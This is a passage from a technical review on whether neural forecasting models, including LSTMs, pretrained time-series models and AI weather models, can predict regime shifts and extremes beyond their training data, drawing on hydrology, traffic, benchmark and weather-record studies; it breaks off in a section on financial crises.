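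Holidays are also an easy case, because everyone knows the date in advance. The Uber results provide little evidence about forecasting a shock that hits every city at once for the first time.

### Why hydrologists pool river basins

Rivers provide the best evidence for this view. Kratzert and colleagues argue that training on varied basins enlarges the "training envelope", the range of conditions in which the data support the model's predictions. If the data include a very humid basin, a record storm in a drier one is less likely to fall outside the range of training inputs. One consequence is their joint model's much higher prediction limit, described in the previous section.

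They also split the 531 US basins into random groups of various sizes and trained and tested a separate LSTM on each group. Median accuracy rose with group size, up to the full set. *The Proper Care and Feeding of CAMELS* (2019) had already reported that extra basins helped even with hundreds in the training set, and that an LSTM variant gained more from them than boosted decision trees did. Conventional river models, by contrast, are most accurate when hydrologists calibrate them to one basin. That practice may explain why 122 of the 150 LSTM papers from 2021 to 2023 that Kratzert and colleagues surveyed trained on individual basins.

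For average accuracy, the amount of relevant data seems to matter more than its diversity. Models trained on groups of similar basins did better than those trained on random groups of the same size, although neither matched the model trained on the full set. The joint model was not better in every basin, and Kratzert and colleagues found no reliable way to predict where it would do worse. It improved the timing and detection of flood peaks only slightly.

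The Swiss LSTMs show a similar limit. Their highest predictions rose when US basins were added to the training data, but stayed far below the largest floods in that data.

### What stable series can teach about a shift

The river example works because basins turn rain into flow in largely similar ways. A regime shift changes the relation between inputs and outputs, so it is less obvious what other series can contribute, but a simple calculation shows one way they can help.

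Suppose every training series fluctuates around its own constant level with independent, normally distributed noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The levels also follow a normal distribution, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If the last $k$ values of a new series average $\bar y$, the best forecast is

$$\hat y=\mu+s(\bar y-\mu),\qquad s=\frac{k\tau^2}{k\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Here $s$ is the slope from the section on unforeseeable shifts, so a shift of $\delta$ away from $\mu$ eventually leaves a bias of $(1-s)\delta$. A network trained on one stable series has $\tau=0$ and $s=0$, so it misses by the entire shift. With $\sigma=1$, $\tau=5$ and a ten-step window, $s$ is 0.996, and a shift of 10 leaves a bias of 0.04. Training has made this network's forecasts almost independent of $\mu$, although none of its training series ever shifted.

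This lesson helps little during the transition. When only three of the ten values come from the new level, the forecast moves about 3 toward that level and misses it by about 7. To learn to discount the seven older values, the network needs training series that break partway through. A smaller collection that contains breaks is therefore more useful for this purpose than a large collection of stable series.

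### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models, the universal models that Dai and colleagues criticize, extend pooling to many fields. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduces Google's model of the same name, which has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. The model is a transformer, which compares different parts of the input window directly instead of carrying a state from step to step. It groups the history into blocks of 32 steps, rescales each series, and predicts nine quantiles for every future step.

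TiRex applies the same idea to a gated recurrent network. It has 35 million parameters and uses the sLSTM, the exponentially gated variant that did worse than the ordinary LSTM in the Swiss trial. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that TiRex treats the future as a run of missing values to fill in, so it doesn't feed its own errors back into later forecasts.

Its successor handles several related series at once and combines the sLSTM with a second type of block from the same xLSTM family. Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026), in *TiRex-2*, also changed how the model scales its inputs. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the observed history, each value $u_t$ becomes

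$$\tilde u_t=\operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{u_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right)$$

except in series made up only of zeros and ones. A value 10 standard deviations above the mean becomes 3.0, and one 100 standard deviations above becomes 5.3, so a huge spike can't swamp the rest of the window. The inverse function, sinh, stretches the outputs again. If the four-unit network from the previous section, with its limit of 3.1 standard deviations, produced its output on this scale, it could forecast up to 11 standard deviations. TiRex-2 still has a ceiling, because it clips its outputs before stretching them in order to suppress implausibly large forecasts. During training, Podest and colleagues also add artificial spikes to the series, including rectangular ones that raise the level for a while and then drop it back.

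When Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, it ranked first among pretrained models on the three main public benchmarks (GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME). The French company Mistral released Timestral on 15 October, and its *Introducing Timestral* (2026) ranks the largest version, with 209 million parameters, first on all three. Recurrent models were not far behind. In the September rankings in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026), the recurrent model TiRex-2 came fifth on GIFT-Eval and fourth on fev-bench. Its error on GIFT-Eval was 5% higher than that of TimesFM-3, which has four times as many parameters.

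These rankings average over many ordinary series, and the statistician Rob Hyndman doubts that they are as strong evidence as developers claim. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* (2026), Hyndman accepts that pretrained models have changed how organisations produce forecasts, but does not accept that they have made forecasts more accurate in general. He says many papers compare pretrained models with badly tuned statistical models.

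Broad training doesn't guarantee simple skills either. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tested three pretrained models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on easy artificial series such as steady trends, regular cycles and series that follow a leading indicator. The models often fell short of near-perfect forecasts, which should have been trivial. Further training of Chronos-2 on some of these patterns made it worse at others. On real sensor data, the models also made too little use of leading indicators. This matters for regime shifts because a leading indicator is often a forecaster's only warning.

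### Traffic between free flow and congestion

Traffic has frequent, well-defined regime changes. On a busy freeway, cars move at about 65 mph or crawl at 10 to 20 mph, and speeds in between rarely last. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three pretrained models on speed records from Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They drew three random sets of 30 sensors from the 50 most congestion-prone in each region, gave the models 14 hours of five-minute readings, and asked for forecasts up to an hour ahead. They classed a forecast period as free flow if every speed exceeded 55 mph, as congested if every speed was below 25 mph, and as a transition otherwise.

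In the Bay Area, the average error an hour ahead was about 3 mph overall but 11 mph in transitions. The models' 90% intervals contained only 55% to 72% of outcomes in transitions, depending on the model. In Los Angeles, the errors were about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor coverage to the shape of the forecasts. When traffic is moving at 55 mph in the early morning rush, it will either keep moving or collapse to around 15 mph. The models gave a single range centred somewhere between 30 and 45 mph, where speeds seldom stay.

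A baseline with no forecasting model looked up what the same sensor had recorded an hour after similar speeds in the past. Its intervals covered 82% of outcomes in transitions, more than those of any pretrained model. Its point forecasts for transitions were about as inaccurate as the models', probably because a single sensor's history rarely shows whether speeds will rise or fall. Readings from sensors further along the road might show this, but the models did not receive them.

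The paper describes the baseline as far less accurate overall, but this is true only in Los Angeles, where the baseline's error was 12.9 mph, compared with about 6 mph for the models. In the Bay Area, the baseline's error was 3.11 mph, compared with 3.04 to 3.09 mph for the models. The Los Angeles figure is also odd because it is higher than the baseline's error during transitions (9.5 mph), which were the hardest periods for every pretrained model.

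Wang and colleagues sorted the periods by outcome, so their coverage figures have the same weakness as scores on extremes picked out afterwards. If speeds collapse in 5% of similar situations, a correct 90% interval can miss every collapse. The baseline reached 82% coverage, so better coverage was possible, though probably with wider intervals. When the researchers replaced some of each model's simulated outcomes with draws from the sensor's own history, the lowest coverage rose from 55% to 71%, but this widened the intervals by roughly 50 to 80%.

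This is a problem for the broad-data view because the regime change happened almost daily, and a few months of records from one sensor contained information that the models had not got from their general training. But the three models (two versions of Chronos and one of Moirai) were older than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody tested whether further training on traffic data would close the gap.

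### False regime changes and real ones

*TS-Fault* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. It tests 21 forecasters on six energy and weather datasets, with four kinds of damage to their inputs. The first is a brief spike shifted in time. The second moves the recent history into an artificial new regime, with a different level, trend and cycle, and deletes blocks of data around the change. The third breaks the usual relations between series, and the fourth spreads a sensor fault from one series to others. The table gives the mean squared error on clean inputs, its average over all four kinds of damage, and the median increase for the first two kinds.

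| Model | Clean | Damaged | Increase, spike | Increase, false regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0% | 9% |
| GRU | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0% | 26% |
| Last value repeated | 1.24 | 129.5 | 0% | 27,400% |
| TimesFM | 0.52 | 162.7 | 8% | 87,200% |
| Chronos | 0.61 | 165.6 | 3% | 69,000% |
| Moirai | 0.68 | 153.1 | 2% | 45,800% |

Averaged within each dataset, the ratio of error on damaged inputs to error on clean inputs was about 1.1 for the two gated networks and between 366 and 555 for the pretrained models. These ratios are weaker evidence against the view than they seem, because Zhao and colleagues damaged only the inputs and left the outcomes to be forecast unchanged, as if the regime change had never happened. In the notation above, a false shift of size $\delta$ causes an error of about $s\delta$, while a real one leaves an error of $(1-s)\delta$. The benchmark measures only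 the first error, so a model that ignores a change of level scores well but would do badly if the change were real.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that pretrained models rely on strong assumptions about how series behave and cannot recover when the input violates them. But the rule that repeats the last value makes no such assumptions, and its error also rose by 27,400%. A simpler explanation is that both follow their inputs. A bounded output layer, which can keep a network from predicting a record flood, may also have protected the gated networks from bad data. A mean squared error of 163 corresponds to a typical miss of about 13, and such a layer may be unable to produce forecasts that far off.

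Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, ran the complementary test with real shifts. They generated series whose level jumped by ten times the noise's standard deviation after 70% of the history and stayed there. TimesFM-3 and several classical models forecast the next 12 steps. The table shows the mean absolute error, scaled by the average step-to-step change in the history.

| Length of history | TimesFM-3 | Exponential smoothing | Last value repeated |
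|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 48 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 96 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Exponential smoothing, which averages past values with more weight on recent ones, was the best classical method at every length. TimesFM-3, the pretrained model, was about 5% better at two lengths and 2 to 5% worse at the other two. With 200 series per length, differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. TimesFM-3 clearly adapted to the break, but so did exponential smoothing, which had no training on other series.

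TimesFM-3 did have better intervals. After the break, its 80% intervals covered 83 to 89% of outcomes. The classical models' intervals covered 97 to more than 99% and were about twice as wide, because those models treated the jump as ordinary noise.

The researchers also shifted about 3% of past values by four to six standard deviations and left the outcomes clean. On series with a break, these outliers made no clear difference to how TimesFM-3 compared with ARIMA, a standard family of linear models. On seasonal series, they moved the comparison in TimesFM-3's favour by 10 to 14%. These results and the small effect of spikes in *TS-Fault* suggest that pretrained models cope fairly well with isolated bad readings. They have more trouble with a sustained change that turns out to be false.

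The good result on breaks may come from training on breaks. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that synthetic training collections contain level shifts and sparse spikes. That explanation would support a narrow version of the view, in which developers have to include the right kind of change in the training data, not just more data.

### When test data leak into training

Developers take much of their training data from the public archives that also supply benchmark test series. A model trained on a test series can partly reproduce the outcomes it was supposed to forecast. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite an analysis by Meyer and colleagues (2025) of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 pretrained models. Only about 6% were absent from every model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

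Even a small leak of test data into the training data could decide a ranking. In September, the top two models on GIFT-Eval were 2.5% apart. If the score were a plain average, a model that had memorised 3% of the test cases and otherwise matched its rival would come first.

For regime shifts, training data can leak information about the test period even if they exclude the test series. The pandemic, for example, disrupted thousands of series in the same weeks. A model trained on European share prices from March 2020 has already learned how share prices moved that month, so its forecasts of American prices for March will probably look better than anyone could have managed at the time. The training data have to end before the crisis begins, because removing only the American series would leave the European prices in.

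To prevent leakage, GIFT-Eval comes with a training collection that leaves out its test datasets, and IBM Research says its own models rank at the top among models "without data leakage". But developers can also tune a model to a fixed test set over repeated attempts without training on it. To counter this, *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) generates new test cases by strengthening features of real series, such as trends or changes of regime. TimesFM-3 still had the lowest error on at least five of the eight features in every group of tests, so familiarity with the old test cases probably does not explain its whole lead over other pretrained models.

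TimesFM-3's record on new data is less impressive against classical models. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared forecasts of 101 monthly US economic series for January 2025 to June 2026, after the period covered by TimesFM-3's documented training data. The scaled error was 0.61 for TimesFM-3 and 0.54 for an automatically selected ARIMA model, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few series accounted for much of TimesFM-3's error. For example, it projected that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue far beyond what actually happened.

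### An experiment that could decide it

The tests so far compare models that differ in architecture, size and training data. A fairer experiment would train the same LSTM separately on three datasets with the same number of examples: one series, many stable series, and many series with breaks. Researchers would then test each version on shifts that occurred after its training data ended and average the errors at each step after the shift. Half of the test cases should be false alarms in which the old level returns, so that a model can't score well by following every jump.

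If broader data are the cure, the version trained on breaks should recover fastest from shifts like those in the other series, without overreacting to the false alarms. If it recovers no faster than the version trained on a single series, the view is wrong. Shifts unlike any in the training data would test the more ambitious claim behind universal models. Dai and colleagues reject that claim because they think series from different fields share too little. If the version trained on breaks had no advantage on these unfamiliar shifts, pooling would still help with rivers and holidays, but not with a new kind of crisis.

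## Can learned models predict floods and weather beyond the record?

Hydrologists can test this directly by removing the large floods from a river model's training data and checking whether the trained model predicts them. Meteorologists have mostly waited for record-breaking weather and then compared the forecasts.

### Training without the large floods

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, trained a single LSTM on daily data from 498 US river basins. For each basin, they estimated the return period of every year's highest flow, which is the average time between floods at least that large. They trained the LSTM only on years whose highest flow had a return period of five years or less, and tested it on years with larger floods. The test floods were therefore larger than any in the training data from the same basin, but not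 necessarily larger than any from other basins.

Frame and colleagues compared the LSTM with the Sacramento model, a conceptual model that moves water through a few stores, and with a mass-conserving LSTM, whose memory represents amounts of water in millimetres. Both were trained on the same kind of years as the LSTM. The team could not recalibrate the third benchmark, the US government's National Water Model, which simulates physical processes on the land surface and in river channels. Government staff had calibrated it on the years 2009–2013, which fall within the test period, without leaving out large floods.

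In the 2022 paper, the LSTM had the smallest average error in peak flow for most classes of large flood. The National Water Model had a slightly smaller error for floods with return periods of 25 to 50 and 50 to 100 years. Frame and colleagues concluded that hydrologists were wrong to expect data-driven models to become unreliable in extreme events.

Frame, Kratzert and colleagues later found that their code had divided the training and test data incorrectly, because it began each year on 10 January instead of 1 October, when the hydrological year starts. They published the corrected results in *Corrigendum to “Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events”* (2023). They also clarified that the models had trained on only the first 13 eligible years after 1981, although the original paper had implied that they trained on all of them.

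| Comparison | 2022 version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and National Water Model, 25 to 100 years | National Water Model slightly ahead | National Water Model ahead |
| LSTM and National Water Model, over 100 years | LSTM ahead | National Water Model ahead |
| LSTM and Sacramento model, all classes | LSTM ahead | LSTM ahead |
| Loss of accuracy as floods get rarer | Faster for the Sacramento model | Similar for both |

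The ranking for large floods changed in only one class, which contains 84 cases (each is one year in one basin). The labels in that class are also uncertain, because some basins had only 26 years of peak flows for estimating a 100-year flood. Frame and colleagues warn that the comparison with the National Water Model is not like for like, because of how that model was calibrated. The last row seems to me the worse result for the LSTM, because it compares models trained on the same data.

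Later papers disagree about what the experiment showed. Baste, Lerch and colleagues write in *The need for uncertainty* that the conceptual model beat the LSTM on the most extreme floods in the corrected version, but the model that beat it was the National Water Model. *HydroTuring* cites the 2022 paper as evidence that deep learning models degrade more than well-calibrated process-based ones beyond the training record, while *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that LSTMs outperform process-based models in such conditions. The corrected results support the narrower claim that an LSTM beats a conceptual model given the same data. They can't show how the LSTM would compare with a National Water Model calibrated without the large floods.

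The mass-conserving LSTM tests the structural view because it has no fixed ceiling. It receives rainfall in millimetres and never passes the stored water through a tanh. Frame and colleagues expected this design to help in unprecedented storms, because an ordinary LSTM can discard surplus water. But removing the ceiling did not solve the problem. In the 2022 paper, the mass-conserving model did worse than the ordinary LSTM on the withheld floods, and after the correction it lost accuracy at a similar rate.

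Their explanation is that a physical constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find. That argument is less convincing outside the training range, where functions that fit the data equally well can give very different answers and a constraint that rules out the wrong ones would be valuable. But conservation of mass rules out relatively few. It doesn't fix how quickly water reaches the river, and this network could also send surplus water to a store that represented evaporation and other losses and did not contribute to river flow.

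### Hybrid models on the same kind of test

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the experiment on 531 US basins with a slightly different split. They compared an LSTM, the conceptual model HBV and the same kind of hybrid as in the Swiss study. Over the whole test period, median efficiency was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV.

For floods with return periods of 5 to 25 years, the LSTM had slightly smaller errors than the other models. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid were about equally accurate, and retraining the same model from a different random start changed the errors more than switching between the two. For floods with return periods above 100 years, HBV was about as accurate as both, but the typical error was close to 60% of the peak, so no model could reproduce these floods satisfactorily.

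The LSTM's theoretical prediction limit was 83.9 mm a day, and its highest actual prediction was 78.9 mm. It would therefore underpredict a flood of 200 mm a day by at least 58%. The effect was clearest in the wet Pacific Northwest, where the hybrid did better than the LSTM on floods rarer than once in 100 years. Seven of the ten basins there with the largest errors had experienced floods above the LSTM's limit.

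The hybrid and HBV have no such limit but still underestimated the largest floods. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest two reasons. HBV has no fast route for water to reach the river, which flattens the peaks. During intense storms, the parameter that the network could adjust daily was already at the end of its permitted range. In two Oregon basins, more water flowed out than the rain data recorded, perhaps because the data were faulty or snow was melting. A model that conserves water can't make up the difference.

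Based on these results, the ceiling is a good explanation for one wet region but a poor one for large floods in general. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also exaggerates the ceiling's importance, because training without large floods keeps the output weights small.

However, restoring those floods to the training data may not be enough. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, an hourly LSTM trained on an unbroken run of years missed the peaks of floods above the 100-year level by 59.4%. Hourly peaks are sharper than daily ones, so the match with the 60% above may be a coincidence. The newer hourly hybrid reduced the LSTM's peak error by about a third and cut the median timing error from 5.5 hours to 3.

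Yang and colleagues also counted how many floods of at least the 50-year level each model predicted to within 20% of the peak and three hours of its timing. Their hybrid predicted 33% more of these floods than the National Water Model and 159% more than an operational LSTM system, so the National Water Model predicted nearly twice as many as the LSTM system. But the LSTM system was also much less accurate overall, with a median efficiency of 0.36 against 0.46, so its poor results on floods may have nothing to do with extrapolation.

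### Flood forecasts for the whole world

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing et al., 2024) presents Google's global flood model, an LSTM that forecasts floods even on rivers without gauges. A network can do this only by applying what it learned on other rivers, so the model is a practical success for the broad-data view. However, forecasting floods on a new river is a different kind of challenge from forecasting a flood larger than any on record.

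Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026) compared Google's model with AIFL, a simpler LSTM that they built at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). At 1,218 shared stations in 2021–2024, median efficiency was 0.62 for Google's model and 0.52 for AIFL, even though Google's model trained on 5,680 gauging stations and AIFL on 18,588 river basins. Google's model combines several sources of rainfall data and learns a distribution of possible flows, whereas AIFL uses one source at a time and minimises squared error. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

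AIFL's record on rare floods is poor. The table shows its results when observed flows set the threshold for a flood.

| Return period | Floods detected | False alarms, as a share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 50% | 58% |
| 5 years | 35% | 63% |
| 10 years | 25% | 71% |
| 20 years | 0% | 88% |

The last row can't describe a single pool of floods, because if a model detected none of them, all its alarms would be false. The figures may be medians or averages across basins. Taccari and colleagues write in their conclusion that AIFL caught a third of 50-year floods, but their table shows it caught none. The numbers for the rarest floods are therefore unreliable.

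The scoring was also strict because predicted and observed floods had to fall on the same day. A flood forecast one day late counted as both a miss and a false alarm. Nearing and colleagues allowed two days, according to Yang and colleagues, so the two models' published flood scores are not comparable.

Taccari and colleagues attribute AIFL's low peaks to training with squared error. On average, the model's own 10-year and 20-year flood levels were about 90% of the observed ones. This 10% shortfall is smaller than the misses above, but it describes the size of a typical large flood, not the model's accuracy on a particular one.

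Errors in the weather forecast also reduce accuracy. AIFL's median Kling–Gupta efficiency (another score on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.66 with rain forecast one day ahead to 0.22 with rain forecast ten days ahead.

### A flood model in invented weather

Records of real floods contain measurement errors and include few very large floods. *HydroTuring* avoids both problems by using synthetic weather. Its 37 tests each check whether a model's output obeys a physical law, and 18 of them do so by comparing two or more runs of the same case, for example with and without an extra storm. The 32 models tested included an LSTM with publicly released weights, from the same line of models as Google's. This LSTM predicts only river flow, so just 11 of the tests applied to it, and it failed six of those.

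| Test | What the LSTM did | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times its size | 7% of the added rain ran off | At least 10% |
| Two years without rain | Flow stayed near 0.3 mm a day | Flow keeps falling |
| Air 3 °C warmer, same rain | Runoff fell by 0.088 per unit of extra evaporative demand | At least 0.10 |
| Snow falls as rain instead | Total runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | Within 5% |
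| Extra storm of 120 mm | Later flow dropped by 0.18 mm a day | No drop |
| Same weather in hourly steps | Total runoff changed by 74% of the rain | Within 10% |

The first row is the result mentioned earlier, in which 35 of 526 mm of added rain (7%) became runoff. That is close to the pass mark, but a simple model that conserves water exactly turned between 56% and 100% of the added rain into runoff. The storm response is consistent with the flattening in the Swiss design-storm experiment. The drought response shows a similar limit at low flows, where the network seems to have learned a minimum flow from its training basins and never predicts less.

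Other failures are less informative about extremes. One came from misusing a daily model. The LSTM has no input for time-step length, so it treated each hourly rain rate as a full day's total. In the warming test, the model came close to the expected response, and it responded more strongly when the researchers also updated its description of the local climate.

The inputs limit what the tests can show. Most of the tests use one invented catchment of 250 km², with soil that can hold 320 mm of water. The LSTM needs a detailed description of each catchment, which the benchmark did not have. The researchers derived some attributes from the first year of invented weather and set the rest to their training averages, so the model was in effect forecasting for an average catchment that does not exist. They also estimated missing weather inputs, such as air pressure, from the ones they had.

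The network may therefore never have received the soil capacity that makes its answer physically impossible. Its failure could reflect a bad response to extreme rain, an unfamiliar combination of inputs, or both. *HydroTuring* acknowledges this problem and reports that, in an early run of a different model, one reasonable choice for a missing attribute cut the variability of its runoff from 1.1 to 0.07 and changed two verdicts. Running the storm test on real, gauged catchments with their true attributes would help separate these explanations, and the project plans to add a version with gauged catchments.

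AI-based models passed 74% of the tests that applied to them, and process-based models passed 76%. We can infer little about LSTMs as a class from these totals, because only one of the seven AI-based models is an LSTM, and it passed 45%. Five of the others are the same mass-conserving network saved at different stages of training, and the remaining one is a hybrid built around HBV. The tests also measure physical consistency, which a model can have while forecasting badly.

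The mass-conserving network's results support the earlier point about conservation. All five versions kept the long-term water balance almost perfectly, yet when the researchers doubled a storm's rainfall, one version produced 1.17 mm of extra runoff for every extra millimetre of rain. The hybrid passed the extreme-storm test, which gives some support for using a river model to simulate the flood, but it failed six other tests.

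### Records of heat, cold and wind

On ordinary days, the best AI weather models match or beat physics-based models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, to test whether this holds for record-breaking weather.

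The study uses ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to define records separately for each month and each cell of a global grid, with cells about 25 km across. A cell's August heat record, for example, is the highest August temperature in four readings a day from 1979 to 2017, roughly the AI models' training period. Every August reading above that record in a test year counts as a record-breaking event, even if an earlier reading that month was higher. The study covers land outside Antarctica, and its test years are 2018 and 2020.

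In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records (about 0.09% of the readings tested), 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These events are unusual but mostly not once-in-a-millennium, since in an unchanging climate a given month in a given cell would have at most a 1 in 40 chance of beating the previous 39 years. The records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break them in many neighbouring cells for days. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest excess in each cell and month, the ranking hardly changed.

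Over all of 2020, the AI models forecast wind more accurately than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather forecast temperature more accurately at most lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for short-range forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

The AI models forecast temperatures that were too low in record heat and too high in record cold, and predicted too few records overall. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model had a soft cap near the most extreme local value in its training data. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew. HRES somewhat underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but much less than the AI models did.

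Pangu-Weather and Fuxi are transformers, and GraphCast is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring points on a mesh. None of them is a gated recurrent network, so the LSTM's ceiling, which follows from its tanh outputs, can't explain their soft cap. All three trained on much the same data, and each produces a single forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes. The result therefore favours explanations based on training or narrow data.

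Many of these records were foreseeable, since HRES forecast them days ahead from observations of the atmosphere available at the time. The AI models started from comparable information but forecast the records less accurately.

The study did not test several newer kinds of model, including probabilistic AI models, which forecast a distribution of outcomes, and hybrids that combine physical equations with learned parts. It also left out ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, which is now operational. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to have similar trouble because those models train on the same historical data, but the study did not test this.

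### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell rewards inflated forecasts, because false alarms never count. Picking out floods afterwards has the same flaw, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Such scoring also penalises forecasts that are moderate because the outcome is uncertain, and a model trained to keep its average error low will tend to produce these.

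Suppose two forecasters have exactly the same information about tomorrow's temperature, measured in standard deviations from normal. One issues forecasts that vary as much as real temperatures do, and they have a correlation of $\rho$ with the outcome. The other minimises squared error, so it multiplies each of those forecasts by $\rho$. If temperatures and forecasts follow a joint normal distribution, then on days when the outcome is $y$ their average shortfalls are

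$$(1-\rho)\,y \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\rho^2)\,y$$

Minimising absolute error instead would produce the same cautious forecasts, because the mean and median of a normal distribution are equal. The table gives the results for $\rho=0.9$.

| Forecaster | Typical error, all days | Average shortfall when $y=4$ | Typical error when $y=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Minimises squared error | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

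The cautious forecaster is slightly more accurate over all days but much less accurate on the extremes, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the extreme. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern, yet neither forecaster in the example has difficulty extrapolating. HRES resembles the full-range forecaster because it simulates one possible course of the weather rather than averaging over many. The reversed ranking on extremes and the growing errors therefore don't by themselves show that the AI models fail beyond their training range.

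Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in two main ways. They treated each forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of a record and measured how many predicted records came true (precision) and how many actual records the model had predicted (recall). They then raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by a multiple of their usual spread, which trades false alarms against misses. In the example above, this adjustment would make the two forecasters perform equally well, since caution changes the size of the forecasts but not their order. In the real data, HRES still did better than each of the AI models, with higher precision at the same recall.

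For the other check, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, keeping those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data predicted a record. In the example, this selection favours the cautious forecaster, whose forecasts are right on average, over the full-range forecaster, whose forecasts are 10% too extreme. HRES still had smaller errors than GraphCast. This set of cases was much smaller and included only one AI model, but the two checks together are good evidence that the weakness is real. Its size is harder to judge, because caution alone probably explains some of the gap in the headline errors.

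The main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 but scored HRES against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. When the researchers scored HRES and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same analysis, HRES again did best on record-breaking events.

The river studies have the same flaw because they sort floods by observed size. Part of the 60% error on the rarest floods would remain even with the best possible forecast. Comparisons between river models are less affected when all the models were fitted to similar measures of squared error, as Acuña Espinoza and colleagues' LSTM and hybrid were. The National Water Model is harder to compare because different people calibrated it for a different purpose.

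### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

In April 2024, Dubai had rain unlike anything in its records, and GraphCast forecast it well. Zhang and colleagues cite this case as a sign that AI models can sometimes handle unprecedented events, perhaps because similar weather systems had produced extreme rain in other regions. If so, GraphCast applied what it had learned from those regions to Dubai. Training one model on many river basins is supposed to work in the same way.

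The Dubai case doesn't directly contradict the study, which left out rainfall. ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases, and the researchers did not consider them good enough for scoring. Dubai is also a single event that people noticed because it was extreme, which makes it a clear example of the forecaster's dilemma. One success doesn't show how often GraphCast predicts heavy rain in a desert that stays dry.

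The records in the study make it hard to generalise from Dubai. They are local, so a temperature that broke the record in Siberia would have been ordinary in many other places. If learning from other regions were generally enough, the AI models should have coped with most of these records. They may have failed because hot days in Siberia and Spain develop differently, which would make similar temperatures elsewhere of little use to the models.

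A more controlled result is consistent with the Dubai case. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which FourCastNet, another AI weather model, forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included them. In the German trial, training on synthetic floods similarly raised the river flood peaks an LSTM could predict. Neither result establishes how similar the training examples must be to the event being forecast.

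### Separating the explanations

An experiment could vary the data, the loss and the architecture separately. To vary the data, researchers would train one network on data with no extreme events of a certain kind in any region. They would train an identical network on the same amount of data, but include such events in every region except the test region. If the second network forecast these events in the test region much better, that would support the broad-data view and make it seem less likely that the Dubai forecast was luck.

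Each network would also need to be trained twice, once on squared error and once to forecast a distribution, to show how much of the shortfall comes from keeping forecasts too close to the average. For rivers, the test should compare an LSTM, an LSTM with an unbounded path from rain to flow, and a process-based model, all fitted to the same data from the same years. The limit on the ordinary LSTM's output would be the main problem if only that model's predictions levelled off as storms grew, but not if both LSTMs fell short by the same amount. The scores should cover every day, with a separate score for the days on which a model predicted an extreme, so that false alarms count against it.

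Real records may be too short to test whether learned models can predict events beyond them. The 84 cases above the 100-year level in the US flood experiment probably came from fewer storms. A long climate simulation could supply thousands of extremes, along with the exact rain and river flow, but it would show only whether a network can extrapolate the simulation's physics. The networks would still need to be tested on the few real floods that nobody had used to build them.

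## Do gated networks lose to simpler models in financial crises?

A hydrologist can take large floods out of a training set and still have plenty left for the test. Financial forecasters have far fewer crises to work with, and most of what they know about gated networks under stress comes from two of them, in 2008 and 2020. In both, the networks predicted the next day's volatility worse than a linear regression on three averages. That result doesn't carry over automatically to other tasks, and forecasters attempt at least three:

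- The return is the percentage change in price from one day to the next.
- Volatility is the typical size of returns, whatever their direction.
- The tail loss is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred.

Daily returns are close to unpredictable, as Christensen, Siggaard and Veliyev (2022) note in *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting*, but volatility is fairly predictable because turbulent days cluster.

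### Forecasts that repeat yesterday's price

A network trained on prices can look very accurate without predicting returns, for example if its forecast for each day is the previous day's price.

| Day | Price | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 99 | 101 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 99 | 1.0% |
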